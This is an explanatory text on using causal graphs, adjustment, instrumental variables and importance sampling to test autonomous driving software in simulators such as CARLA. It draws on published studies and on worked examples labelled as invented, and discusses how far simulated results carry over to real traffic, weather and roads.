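A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with arrows running from possible causes to their effects. The arrows may not form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect that the arrow would only allow for.

Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a small example with three variables:

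- road type → target speed
- road type → distance from the lane centre
- target speed → distance from the lane centre

Road type is a confounder here, because it influences both the speed and the position in the lane. These invented logs show the damage it can do. The software usually slows down for bends, so most of the slow runs took place on bends:

| Road | Speed | Runs | Lane departures | Rate |
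|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Slow | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Straight | Fast | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Bend | Slow | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Bend | Fast | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Driving fast is more dangerous on each type of road, even though the car left its lane in 12.8% of fast runs overall, compared with 16.4% of slow ones.

Adjustment removes the confounding by comparing speeds within each type of road and then averaging over the roads. With *D* for a lane departure, *V* for speed and *R* for road type, the formula is

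P(*D* | do(*V* = *v*)) = Σᵣ P(*D* | *V* = *v*, *R* = *r*) · P(*R* = *r*)

The notation do(*V* = *v*) means that somebody sets the speed to *v* rather than just observing it. Half of the runs took place on each type of road, so the adjusted rate is (2 + 20)/2 = 11% for slow driving and (6 + 40)/2 = 23% for fast driving. Driving fast therefore raises the rate by 12 percentage points.

If the engineer had assigned speeds by coin toss, road type could not have influenced speed, and she could have compared the totals directly.

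Adjusting for everything in the log can create false associations, because some variables are colliders, meaning that two other variables both affect them. Suppose worn tyres and driver error each cause crashes and are otherwise unrelated. Among crashed cars with good tyres, driver error will be more common than usual, because something must have caused the crash. Looking only at crashes therefore creates a link between worn tyres and driver error that doesn't exist on the road. The graph shows which variables to adjust for and which to leave alone.

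### A case study in CARLA

Foster and colleagues used a causal graph to test three requirements in CARLA. They ran four driving programs on the simplest of its maps. The projects TCP and CARLA Garage each supplied a neural network that drives from sensor data and a "privileged" driver that receives the true positions of everything around it. The researchers based one graph for all three requirements on CARLA's documentation and their own knowledge, and assumed that the inputs a tester chooses don't affect one another. They used the scenarios that came with the programs, 300 for TCP and 132 for CARLA Garage, and stopped each run at the first infraction.

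The first requirement was that CARLA's public ranking of driving software applies the right penalties. The ranking computes

driving score = penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share driven outside the lane)

The penalty is 1 for a clean run, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Driving outside the lane interacts with distance, because it changes how much each completed kilometre adds to the score. The researchers grouped the runs by infraction and estimated each group's penalty by regression. When the regression included this interaction, every penalty they could estimate was exactly right. Without it, two tests of CARLA Garage's neural network failed although the scoring was correct. For example, the estimated penalty for hitting a vehicle was 0.48 instead of 0.60.

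This shows what goes wrong when an analysis leaves out an interaction. It is weaker evidence for the method, because the regression had the same form as the scoring formula. Anyone with the logs could have found the penalty by dividing each score by the other two terms.

The second requirement was that the choice of car should not affect infractions. Each program drove a Lincoln saloon and a BMW Isetta, a tiny car from the 1950s. The outcome was the average penalty factor, so a negative effect means worse driving in the BMW:

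| Driving program | Every scenario in both cars | Half the scenarios in each car |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, neural network | −0.111 | −0.115 |
| CARLA Garage, neural network | −0.112 | −0.102 |
| TCP, privileged | +0.013 | +0.018 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | +0.006 | +0.003 |

Only the last program met the requirement. The neural networks had trained only in the Lincoln and drove considerably worse in the BMW. A drop of 0.11 would result if 28 of every 100 clean runs had ended in a collision with a vehicle.

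TCP's privileged driver unexpectedly did slightly better in the BMW. Foster and colleagues found that some scenarios start with the car already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light. This happens less often with the BMW because it is shorter. The choice of car therefore caused the difference in score without changing how well the program drives.

The last column of the table shows whether the method works on less controlled data. Each program drove the first half of the scenarios in the Lincoln and the second half in the BMW, and the verdicts stayed the same. But this split gave the two cars different routes. If the second half had contained harder routes, the analysis would have attributed their effect to the BMW, because it didn't adjust for the route. The agreement suggests that the two halves were about equally hard, which an engineer can't assume in other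 tests.

### Adjusting for a variable nobody recorded

The third requirement was that a newer version of CARLA should not run more slowly than the old one. The researchers measured how many seconds of real time CARLA takes to simulate one second. Traffic confounds this measure because busy roads make a drive last longer and also make each simulated second take more computation. Neither program logged the traffic, so the researchers couldn't adjust for it in the usual way.

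They instead used an instrumental variable, which affects the supposed cause, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Their instrument was route length. Suppose an extra 100 metres adds 10 simulated seconds and 45 real seconds to a drive. Dividing 45 by 10 gives 4.5 real seconds per simulated second, without any traffic data. The calculation assumes linear relationships.

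To check the result, Foster and colleagues modified TCP to record its traffic and worked out CARLA Garage's traffic from its code. They then adjusted for it directly:

| Driving program | Estimate with route length, old → new version | Estimate with known traffic, old → new version |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, neural network | 4.47 → 6.83 | 4.52 → 6.68 |
| TCP, privileged | 3.89 → 6.31 | 3.84 → 6.18 |
| CARLA Garage, neural network | 6.41 → 8.52 | 6.78 → 9.01 |
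| CARLA Garage, privileged | 7.75 → 8.38 | 7.16 → 7.81 |

Both methods show that the new version is slower. The verdicts differed only for CARLA Garage's privileged driver, which passed when the researchers adjusted for known traffic because the two versions' confidence intervals overlapped slightly. Passing a version because the intervals overlap is too lenient, since two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant. Here the difference is 0.65, with an interval of roughly 0.15 to 1.15.

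The experiment doesn't show that the instrument corrected a harmful bias, because there was hardly any bias to correct. The estimates that ignored traffic were almost the same as those that adjusted for it, and closer to them than the instrument's estimates were. CARLA Garage always requests 120 vehicles and at most one pedestrian, so traffic varied too little to confound the estimates much.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the requirements and drew the graph themselves, which may have favoured their method. They tested only one platform, and they say the main barrier to wider use is the knowledge needed to draw a graph. Their data covered only the infractions that happened to occur, and some types occurred once or never.

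Statistical checks can show that an estimate is fragile, but they can't confirm that the causal graph behind it is correct. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) uses two such checks. One replaces the supposed cause with a placebo that should have no effect, so the estimate should fall to about zero. The other adds a random variable as if it were a confounder, which should change the estimate little. An estimate can pass both checks even if the graph omits a real confounder.

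### Using a causal model to choose the next test

Giamattei and colleagues use causal graphs to find failures faster. Their method, CART, learns the graph from earlier test results, so an expert doesn't have to draw it. It then uses the graph to estimate what would happen if one input changed, such as the weather or the target speed. It runs only the most promising test in the simulator, adds the result to its data and updates the graph.

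The researchers tried CART on Pylot, a driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Each test had 16 inputs, and the car had to meet six requirements, including avoiding other vehicles and reaching its destination. They ran each method 20 times for two hours. A test took about nine minutes, so each run could fit about 13 tests, and the car could violate several requirements in one test.

| Method | Average violations per session |
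|---|---|
| CART, starting from 100 earlier tests | 13.65 |
| CART, starting from 39 earlier tests | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA, starting from the same 100 tests | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA, starting from the same 39 tests | 9.45 |
| Random search | 5.25 |

SAMOTA predicts test results with ordinary machine learning. With 100 earlier tests, CART found significantly more violations than SAMOTA, but with 39, the difference could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison that rewarded finding violations of different requirements, CART with 100 earlier tests typically found violations of three of the six, and random search found violations of two. No method made the car come too close to a pedestrian.

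The 100 starting tests take about 15 hours to run, so a team that already has them gains the most. Another drawback is that CART's tests were more alike than SAMOTA's when it searched for as many violations as possible.

A graph can be useful for choosing tests even if it gets the causes wrong. The graph that CART learned has an arrow from road type to target speed, but the tester sets both inputs. If the tester draws them independently, neither can influence the other. The arrow may reflect which tests CART had chosen earlier. Foster and colleagues point out that a graph learned from a system's behaviour includes the system's bugs, so it can't be the standard for judging that behaviour.

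Other search methods have the same weakness. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a new graph from the time steps of each run and then mostly alters the vehicles with the largest estimated effect. The learning algorithm assumes linear effects and continuous random variation, but the data are zeros and ones that record, for example, whether a vehicle occupies a certain area. The estimates may be good enough for deciding which vehicle to move next, but they are a poor basis for telling a developer why the car crashed.

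### Why failures found by a search are a biased sample

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, 2026) reports a method whose scenarios ended in a collision about 91% of the time. Because the method is designed to search for failures, that figure measures how well the search works and doesn't show how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

The selection also distorts the patterns among the failures. Take an invented pedestrian detector that misses 50% of pedestrians who step out late and 10% of those who step out early. The car's speed makes no difference to it. An engineer runs 100 tests of each combination, but the search keeps only the dangerous encounters. A slow car with an early pedestrian is never dangerous:

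| Car | Pedestrian steps out | Runs | Missed | Kept by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Early | 100 | 10 | No |
| Slow | Late | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Fast | Early | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Fast | Late | 100 | 50 | Yes |

The detector misses 30% of pedestrians at either speed across all 400 runs, but in the 300 runs that the search kept, it misses 50% at low speed and 30% at high speed. A decision tree given only the speed would produce the rule "slow car, missed pedestrian". The rule is accurate for the sample, but slowing the car down doesn't cause misses. Keeping only dangerous runs creates the association between low speed and misses because danger is a collider, affected by both the car's speed and when the pedestrian steps out. If the engineer also records that timing, the tree can identify it as the cause.

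The decision trees that Borg and colleagues fitted to PeVi's results have this limitation, because they learned only from collisions and near misses.

A search can also miss most of the region where a system fails. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) compares random testing with NSGA-II, the algorithm that chose the PeVi scenarios, on an automated valet-parking system that encounters a crossing pedestrian. Random tests covered the failing region better under one definition of failure, and the two methods covered it equally well under two stricter definitions. When NSGA-II has two goals, such as a small distance and a high speed, it moves towards the best trade-offs between them. These trade-offs form a line, while the failures fill an area. A rule fitted to tests near the line may not hold in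 the rest of the area.

It is easy to read too much into a list of failures, even without a search. Giamattei and colleagues list ten tests in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle. Nine had a two-wheeler in front, in the adjacent lane or in the opposite lane, and the researchers suggest that Pylot may be bad at detecting two-wheelers. But if each of these three positions independently had a two-wheeler in half of all tests, seven in eight tests would include at least one, so nine out of ten would be about what chance would produce. A two-wheeler in front is a better candidate for the cause, because it appears in eight of the ten failures and in neither of the two passing tests listed with them.

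A rule can also be correct without pointing to a defect. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learned rules for an aircraft autopilot that sometimes failed to reach its target altitude. One rule was that the autopilot fails when the nose points down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook requires the pilot to avoid that situation, so the failure is not the autopilot's fault. Similarly, a car at 20 m/s will hit a pedestrian who appears 5 metres ahead, whatever its software does.

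An engineer should therefore treat a rule from a search as a hypothesis. She can test it by choosing new runs herself and changing only the factor in the rule. In the invented example, she would run slow and fast cars with the same step-out times, and the supposed effect of speed would disappear.

### Replaying a recorded drive with one change

Engineers can also start from a real event on the road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what the company's software would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Each simulation uses the recorded behaviour of all road users up to the takeover and then continues for a few seconds. This is more realistic than an invented scene, but everything after the takeover is simulated.

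Recorded traffic doesn't react to the simulated car, so if new software makes that car brake earlier, the car behind may run into it. *scenario.center* (2024), a database of recorded traffic, handles such conflicts by replacing the recorded path with a driver model. This removes the unrealistic collision, but the engineer has now changed both the software and the behaviour of the car behind.

The replay can also differ from the recording before anyone changes anything. Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, recorded a prototype car driving itself at 100 km/h while another car cut in from the left and braked. They rebuilt the scenario in a simulator and ran the same driving function. In the simulator, the function reacted about a second earlier (28 metres at that speed) and began to move into the left lane,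 whereas on the road it had only braked. The estimated accident risk was more than ten times higher on the road than in the replay.

Wagner and colleagues had also measured both cars' positions with a satellite system accurate to about a centimetre, so they could look for the reason. The prototype's sensors placed the other car about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h this error accounts for only 0.05 seconds. The sensors also reported changes in the other car's speed and direction late, because the software usually works these out from successive positions. To describe the scenario for the simulator, the researchers had to make the positions and speeds consistent, which removed the delay. The driving function therefore detected the other car's braking sooner in the simulator.

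This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by elimination. They didn't put the delay back into the simulation to see whether the original behaviour returned. They propose sensor models that would do this but leave them to later work. The evidence also comes from a single drive, so it is unclear how common such a shift is.

Suppose an engineer replays this drive with new software. The function reacted 3.0 seconds into the recording, it reacts after 2.0 seconds in the unchanged replay, and the new version reacts after 1.9 seconds. The new version is 0.1 seconds faster than the unchanged replay, but she will credit it with an improvement of 1.1 seconds if she compares it with the recording. So she should always run the unchanged replay first and use it as the baseline. Even then, the 0.1 seconds applies to a car that is swerving, and the improvement might be different for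 one that only brakes.

*Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in CARLA, has a mode that helps to identify the causes of simulated failures. The simulated car follows the recorded path frame by frame, so an engineer can compare simulated and real camera images from the same positions. If the images differ, she has found one possible cause before the driving software makes any decisions.

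Changing the other car's behaviour is harder than changing the software. Wagner and colleagues also produced 300 variations of the cut-in, and found that they couldn't simply move the point where the other car changes lane, because its speed jumps if its position changes but its timing doesn't. They had to fit a new smooth path each time, which also altered the car's speed and direction. As they expected, the prototype's behaviour in these variations stayed close to the unchanged replay, not the recorded drive, because all 300 tests, like the replay, lacked the sensor delay.

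## Extending a result to traffic, weather and road geometry

An engineer who has shown that new software reduces failures in her test scenes usually wants to claim that it will reduce failures across the whole operational design domain. To support this, she needs to know how often each condition occurs in that domain and how large the effect is in each one. She also needs reason to believe that the simulator gets those effects right.

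### Averaging an effect over the target conditions

If the engineer has measured the effect in every relevant kind of scene, the overall effect is a weighted average:

Δ* = Σₛ *w*ₛ · Δ(*s*, *m*)

Here Δ(*s*, *m*) is the effect in scene *s* and simulator *m*, as before, and *w*ₛ is the share of encounters in the target domain that happen in scenes like *s*. The shares add up to 1.

In the invented detector example, the new detector lowers the miss rate by 6 percentage points in clear weather and raises it by 8 in heavy rain. If 90% of encounters with pedestrians happen in clear weather and 10% in heavy rain, the average effect is 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × 8 = −4.6 points, so the new detector misses fewer pedestrians. If the split is half and half, the effect is +1 point, as with the random scenes earlier, and the old detector is better. The two detectors perform equally well when 43% of encounters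 happen in heavy rain, so the same test results can justify opposite decisions in a city below that share and a city above it.

The shares have to be in the same unit as the outcome. A miss rate is measured per encounter, so rain should be weighted by its share of encounters, not its share of hours. If it rains 10% of the time but only half as many people walk in the rain, rain accounts for about 5% of encounters, and the improvement is 5.3 points.

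The target conditions also affect how the engineer should divide her runs. If she splits 600 runs evenly between clear weather and rain, the improvement of 4.6 points has a margin of about 5.2 points either way, so it could be due to chance. If she does only about 94 of the 600 runs in rain, the margin falls to about 4.3 points, because most of the runs are then in clear weather, which has the most weight in the average.

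Where conditions interact, a tester needs to know how often each combination occurs. Suppose 10% of encounters happen in rain and 30% in the dark. If rain and darkness were unrelated, 3% of encounters would happen in dark rain, but in a city with wet winters the figure might be 6%. If the vehicle's detector fails mainly in dark rain, a tester who assumed 3% would expect only about half as many failures as will occur in the city.

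### Conditions nobody tested

Now suppose that 88% of encounters happen in clear weather, 9% in rain and 3% in fog, and that the engineer has never tested fog. Clear weather and rain together contribute −4.6 points to the average effect. Fog contributes 0.03 times its own effect, which she cannot estimate by reweighting the other results. If she drops fog and rescales the other two shares to 100%, she gets −4.7 points, but this assumes that the effect in fog equals the weighted average effect in clear weather and rain.

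She can still set limits on the overall effect. The effect in fog must lie between −100 and +100 points, so it contributes between −3 and +3 points, and the overall effect lies between −7.6 and −1.6. That whole range is negative, so the new detector is better on average whatever its effect in fog.

This argument works for miss rates of several per cent, but it fails for crash rates. If a car crashes once in a million encounters in clear weather or rain and once in a thousand in fog, the 3% of encounters that happen in fog account for 97% of the crashes. An engineer who makes a claim about crashes has to test in fog or exclude it from the operational design domain.

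Filling gaps between tested conditions is easier than going beyond them, but it also requires an assumption. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving test in which a car has to pass a set of cases for each skill. For cut-ins, the cases differ in the distance and relative speed of the other vehicle. The researchers assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they place the cases closer together where the driving is harder. *Part II* (2026) applies the test with 36 cut-in cases, run three times each, at a 95% confidence level. But for cut-ins the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the 95% depends on that choice. Three runs are also few, since a car that fails a case in 10% of runs would pass three in a row 73%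 of the time.

### When a measured effect carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, remark that researchers like to list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions under which a result carries over. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population from experiments elsewhere plus observations of the new population.

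Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles, whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · P\*(*z*)

where *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The effects within each age group come from the experiment, and the age distribution comes from the new city. In the rain example the simulator takes the place of Los Angeles, the road takes the place of New York, and *z* is the weather.

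Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumptions visible with a selection diagram, a causal graph with a marker wherever the two populations may differ. For the detector, the graph has arrows from the detector and the weather to missed pedestrians. A marker on the weather means that it rains more often in one place than in the other, which reweighting corrects for. A marker on missed pedestrians means that the detector behaves differently in the same weather, for instance because the simulator leaves out water drops on the lens, and reweighting can't correct for that. If every variable has a marker, nothing measured in the simulator carries over.

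Weighting by the wrong variable can also give a wrong answer. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with language skills, which may be a proxy for age but don't themselves change how people respond to treatment. In a driving study, a wet road can similarly be a proxy for rain. Suppose falling rain affects the detector but a wet road doesn't, and roads in the simulator are wet only while it rains. In the city, 20% of encounters happen on wet roads, but only 10% happen in rain. An engineer who weights her results by road surface calculates 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 8 = −3.2 points, when the correct figure is −4.6.

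The formula also fails if the software changes the variable used for weighting. Suppose that two versions of a driving program both hit pedestrians in 1% of dangerous encounters at 30 km/h and in 3% at 50 km/h. The old version drives at 50 km/h in 20% of encounters and the new one in 60%, and otherwise both drive at 30 km/h. The versions are equally safe at each speed, so a weighted average of the differences between them is zero. But the old version hits pedestrians in 1.4% of encounters and the new one in 2.2%, because the new one drives at 50 km/h more often. The engineer has to weight each version's results by the speeds that version would choose.

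### Estimating rare crashes with importance sampling

Even with the right weights, estimating a crash rate takes a huge number of ordinary runs. In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously in one run out of 10,000, and the software crashes in 5% of these cut-ins. An engineer would need about 5 million runs to see 25 crashes.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common and corrects for it afterwards. If the engineer makes the cut-in happen in half of her runs, 1,000 runs contain 500 cut-ins and about 25 crashes. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times as frequent as on the road, so she counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. That gives 0.005 crashes in 1,000 runs, or 5 in a million, which is the correct rate. In general,

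P(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *W*(*x*ᵢ) · *C*(*x*ᵢ), with *W*(*x*) = P(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

where *C* is 1 if run *x*ᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(*x*) is the probability of that run in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. For a run with many time steps, *W* is the product of the ratios at each step.

The method requires every sequence of events that can end in a crash to have a nonzero probability in the altered traffic. It also requires the correct P(*x*). If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the engineer believes, her estimate of the rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true rate, however many runs she adds.

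An early study, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), used importance sampling with learned models of other drivers and produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. The savings shrink when engineers alter the behaviour of many vehicles over many seconds, because the weights then vary enormously from run to run. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, got round this by altering one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments:

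1. From recordings of drivers in Michigan, they calculated how often a driver in a given situation chooses each of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration). Simulated drivers pick manoeuvres at these frequencies once a second.
2. For each manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, they multiplied its frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. They treated the car's software as a black box, so a simple driver model stood in for it in this estimate.
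3. The vehicle with the highest total picked its next manoeuvre from a mixture of ordinary and dangerous choices. All the others drove normally.
4. They multiplied each crash by its weight.

This changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car. The researchers tested two driving programs on a simulated motorway in runs of 400 metres, until they knew the crash rate to within 30%:

| Driving program | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Saving |
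|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The savings depend on the settings and on chance. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with each of three mixtures, the average saving ranged from about 240 to 390 times for the rule-based program and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the other program. Importance sampling can also appear more precise than it is if a rare crash with a large weight has not yet turned up.

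Feng and colleagues found the same rates for five types of collision in ordinary and altered traffic, and they describe their method as unbiased. It is unbiased relative to their ordinary simulated traffic, since both sets of runs use the same simulated drivers. The recordings used to model those drivers came only from dry motorways in daylight, at speeds of 20 to 40 m/s, and each simulated driver chooses independently of what the others are about to do. The method saves computer time, but it gives no information about rain or city streets.

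Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, have since built a city version. They simulated Mcity, a University of Michigan test site with six signalised junctions and three roundabouts, and had the open-source system Autoware.Universe drive about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times that of human drivers in Michigan. Importance sampling is useful for systems that are nearly as safe as people, but a system that crashes about every 330 miles hardly needs it, because 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would contain about 30 crashes.

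The estimate applies to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph limit. Liu and colleagues also gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes that camera or lidar errors would cause.

Engineers could use the same idea when they choose routes for road tests. Companies already favour difficult routes because they learn more from them, and the review *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests that importance sampling could correct for that choice. Engineers would need to know how common each kind of route is in ordinary driving.

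### Traffic that reacts and traffic that doesn't

Importance sampling depends on realistic simulated drivers, and so does every other closed-loop result with traffic in it. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment that rebuilds recorded scenes, provides a measure of how far replayed traffic, which can't react, distorts results. Its developers ran four planners through the same scenes twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that followed the same routes but could react:

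| Outcome in 656 episodes | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, planner not at fault | 195 | 9 |
| Collision, planner at fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all of the collisions that were not the planner's fault disappeared. Typically, a replayed vehicle had hit the back of a car that had slowed down or left its recorded path. The increase in at-fault collisions was small enough to be due to chance. The planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, though those with adjacent ranks were too close to separate. In this experiment, replay was reasonable for telling good planners from bad ones but poor for estimating how often a planner crashes.

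The scores in *CaRL* (2025) are less reassuring about rankings. They come from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives, which gives each driver a score from 0 to 100:

| Driver | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The human's own recorded path | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 90 | 83 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The same recorded human path scores best of these three in replayed traffic and worst in reactive traffic. It suited the drivers who were actually there, but the simulated drivers leave different gaps and arrive at different times. Reactive traffic therefore doesn't necessarily give a more accurate result, since the low score may show only that the simulated drivers behave differently from the recorded ones.

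NuPlan's reactive vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a driver's acceleration from the speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Feng and colleagues found that two versions of it produced unnatural distributions of speeds and gaps when compared with traffic in Michigan. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because other researchers had tuned these versions on traffic in Virginia and Shanghai. When *AETHER*'s developers replaced their traffic with a few vehicles that followed this model, about half of the episodes changed outcome and the scores rose. That test changed the amount of traffic as well as its behaviour, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the driver model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with drivers learned from data, and its developers report that these drivers behave more realistically and with more variety.

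Liu and colleagues tried to make their simulated drivers crash the way people do. At each step a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which leads to dangerous cut-ins and missed red lights. They then adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled police statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the adjustment was designed to produce this close match, the match is weak evidence that the same drivers would crash at a realistic rate on another road network.

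None of these checks covers how people respond to an automated car that does something unusual, such as stopping for no visible reason. The recordings contain few such moments, and *AETHER*'s developers state that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. An engineer can partly guard against this by running the comparison with replayed traffic and with at least two driver models, and checking whether the new software is better in all of them.

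### Rain, fog and darkness

Rain puts drops on the camera lens, scatters lidar pulses, makes the road slippery and changes how other people drive. A simulator may model one of these effects well and ignore the rest.

A detector that copes with simulated even fog in daylight may fail in patchy fog or in fog at night. In even fog, an object's contrast at distance *d* is multiplied by e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 30% of their contrast. A simulator can apply this factor to every pixel. But fog on a road is often patchy, and at night it scatters the car's own headlight beams back into the camera. The formula also leaves out the lidar pulses that bounce off the droplets.

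To check simulated fog, researchers would have to put a pedestrian in front of the sensors in real fog, measure the visibility, simulate the same scene, and compare the distances at which the detector finds the pedestrian. Comparing only the images wouldn't show whether the differences matter for driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. They add that measuring several of these still doesn't show which discrepancy changed a test's verdict.

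Collision records are a rougher check. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi's *Synthetic vs. Real* compares 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real collisions involving automated cars, which companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The simulated collisions come from DeepScenario, a public dataset whose creators used search methods to find dangerous scenarios for the driving system Apollo on a simulated map of San Francisco.

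| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Cloud or fog | 8.5% | Never simulated |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario's creators used rain and clear weather equally often, and the number of collisions was almost the same in each, with 516 in rain and 533 in clear weather. Simulated rain therefore made no visible difference, so the second row isn't evidence that DeepScenario makes rain ten times too dangerous. Apollo may drive as well in rain as in sunshine, or the simulator may have made rain too easy. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator had a noticeable reality gap, and gave weather as an example. The weather stayed constant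 until an instruction changed it, and then it changed instantly. The simulator also couldn't produce snow or roadworks.

The California figure is just as hard to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their cars drove in the rain. The danger of rain relative to dry weather depends on that share:

| Share of driving done in rain | Collision rate in rain compared with other weather |
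|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 times as high |
| 5% | About the same |
| 10% | Half as high |

Song and colleagues compared the figure with the share of days with precipitation in 2023, which was 18.6% in San Francisco and 11.8% in San Diego. But a rainy day may have only an hour of rain, and companies may keep their test cars off wet roads. The researchers accept that they can't establish a causal effect without knowing how the companies arranged their tests.

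Giving DeepScenario's rainy scenarios less weight can't turn it into a sample of real collisions. As with PeVi, a search picked the scenarios, so their frequencies don't reflect ordinary driving. DeepScenario also has no cloud or fog, and its roads are wet exactly when it rains. In the California reports, 4 of the 17 collisions on wet roads happened when it wasn't raining.

Song and colleagues also compared individual simulated collisions with real ones, describing each by weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. DeepScenario contained 24 distinct combinations, and 17 of them also appeared among the 40 in the California reports. The researchers conclude that the simulated collisions are similar to real ones. This is weak evidence because the five labels leave out speeds, distances and manoeuvres, so a bump at walking pace and a fatal crash could have the same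 description.

### Bends, hills and junctions

Road geometry is easier to account for than weather because maps record it. Suppose a lane-keeping system leaves its lane on 0% of straight stretches, 1% of gentle bends and 20% of sharp ones. If a test generator produces the three in equal numbers, the average departure rate is 7%. If a map shows that the operational design domain consists of 85% straight stretches, 14% gentle bends and 1% sharp ones, the expected rate is 0.34%, and more than half of the departures happen on the sharp bends. The engineer should therefore take most of her extra measurements there.

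Reweighting works only for features that the generated roads contain. The lane-keeping experiments with BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator varied the number and sharpness of the bends but kept the road flat. Their results can't be reweighted for hills, which affect braking and perception. A car that stops in 29 metres from 20 m/s on a level road needs 33 metres down a 10% slope with the same brake force.

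The effect on perception can be larger. Software that assumes a flat road can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of her feet in the camera image. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, and the road rises at 1% from the car onwards, her feet are 0.4 metres higher than the software assumes, so it estimates that she is 55 metres away. This error never occurs on a flat simulated road. Software that also uses lidar would avoid it, so engineers need to know how the system under test measures distance before deciding that hills don't matter.

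Road layout changes what other vehicles do, as well as how the car moves. In the driving test by Liu and colleagues, Autoware.Universe did very differently in different layouts:

| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Following a car on a straight road | 0% |
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 0% |
| Person crossing elsewhere | 79% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |

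The researchers set the difficulty of the cases separately for each situation, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the layout. But they still show that a perfect score on a straight road or at a crosswalk can't be extended to the rest of a city.

The simulated laps also exposed a fault that a list of standard situations would probably have missed. When another vehicle slightly entered the car's path at one small roundabout, the software planned a new path and then got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. When engineers can't predict which combination of road shape and traffic will cause a fault, long drives through varied layouts are a better way to find it than adding one feature at a time.

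### Scenes rebuilt or generated by learned models

Building varied scenes by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use machine-learning models to make them. One approach reconstructs a street from a recorded drive, often with Gaussian splatting. This technique represents the street as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until images rendered from the recording car's positions match the recorded ones. The program can then render the street from other positions.

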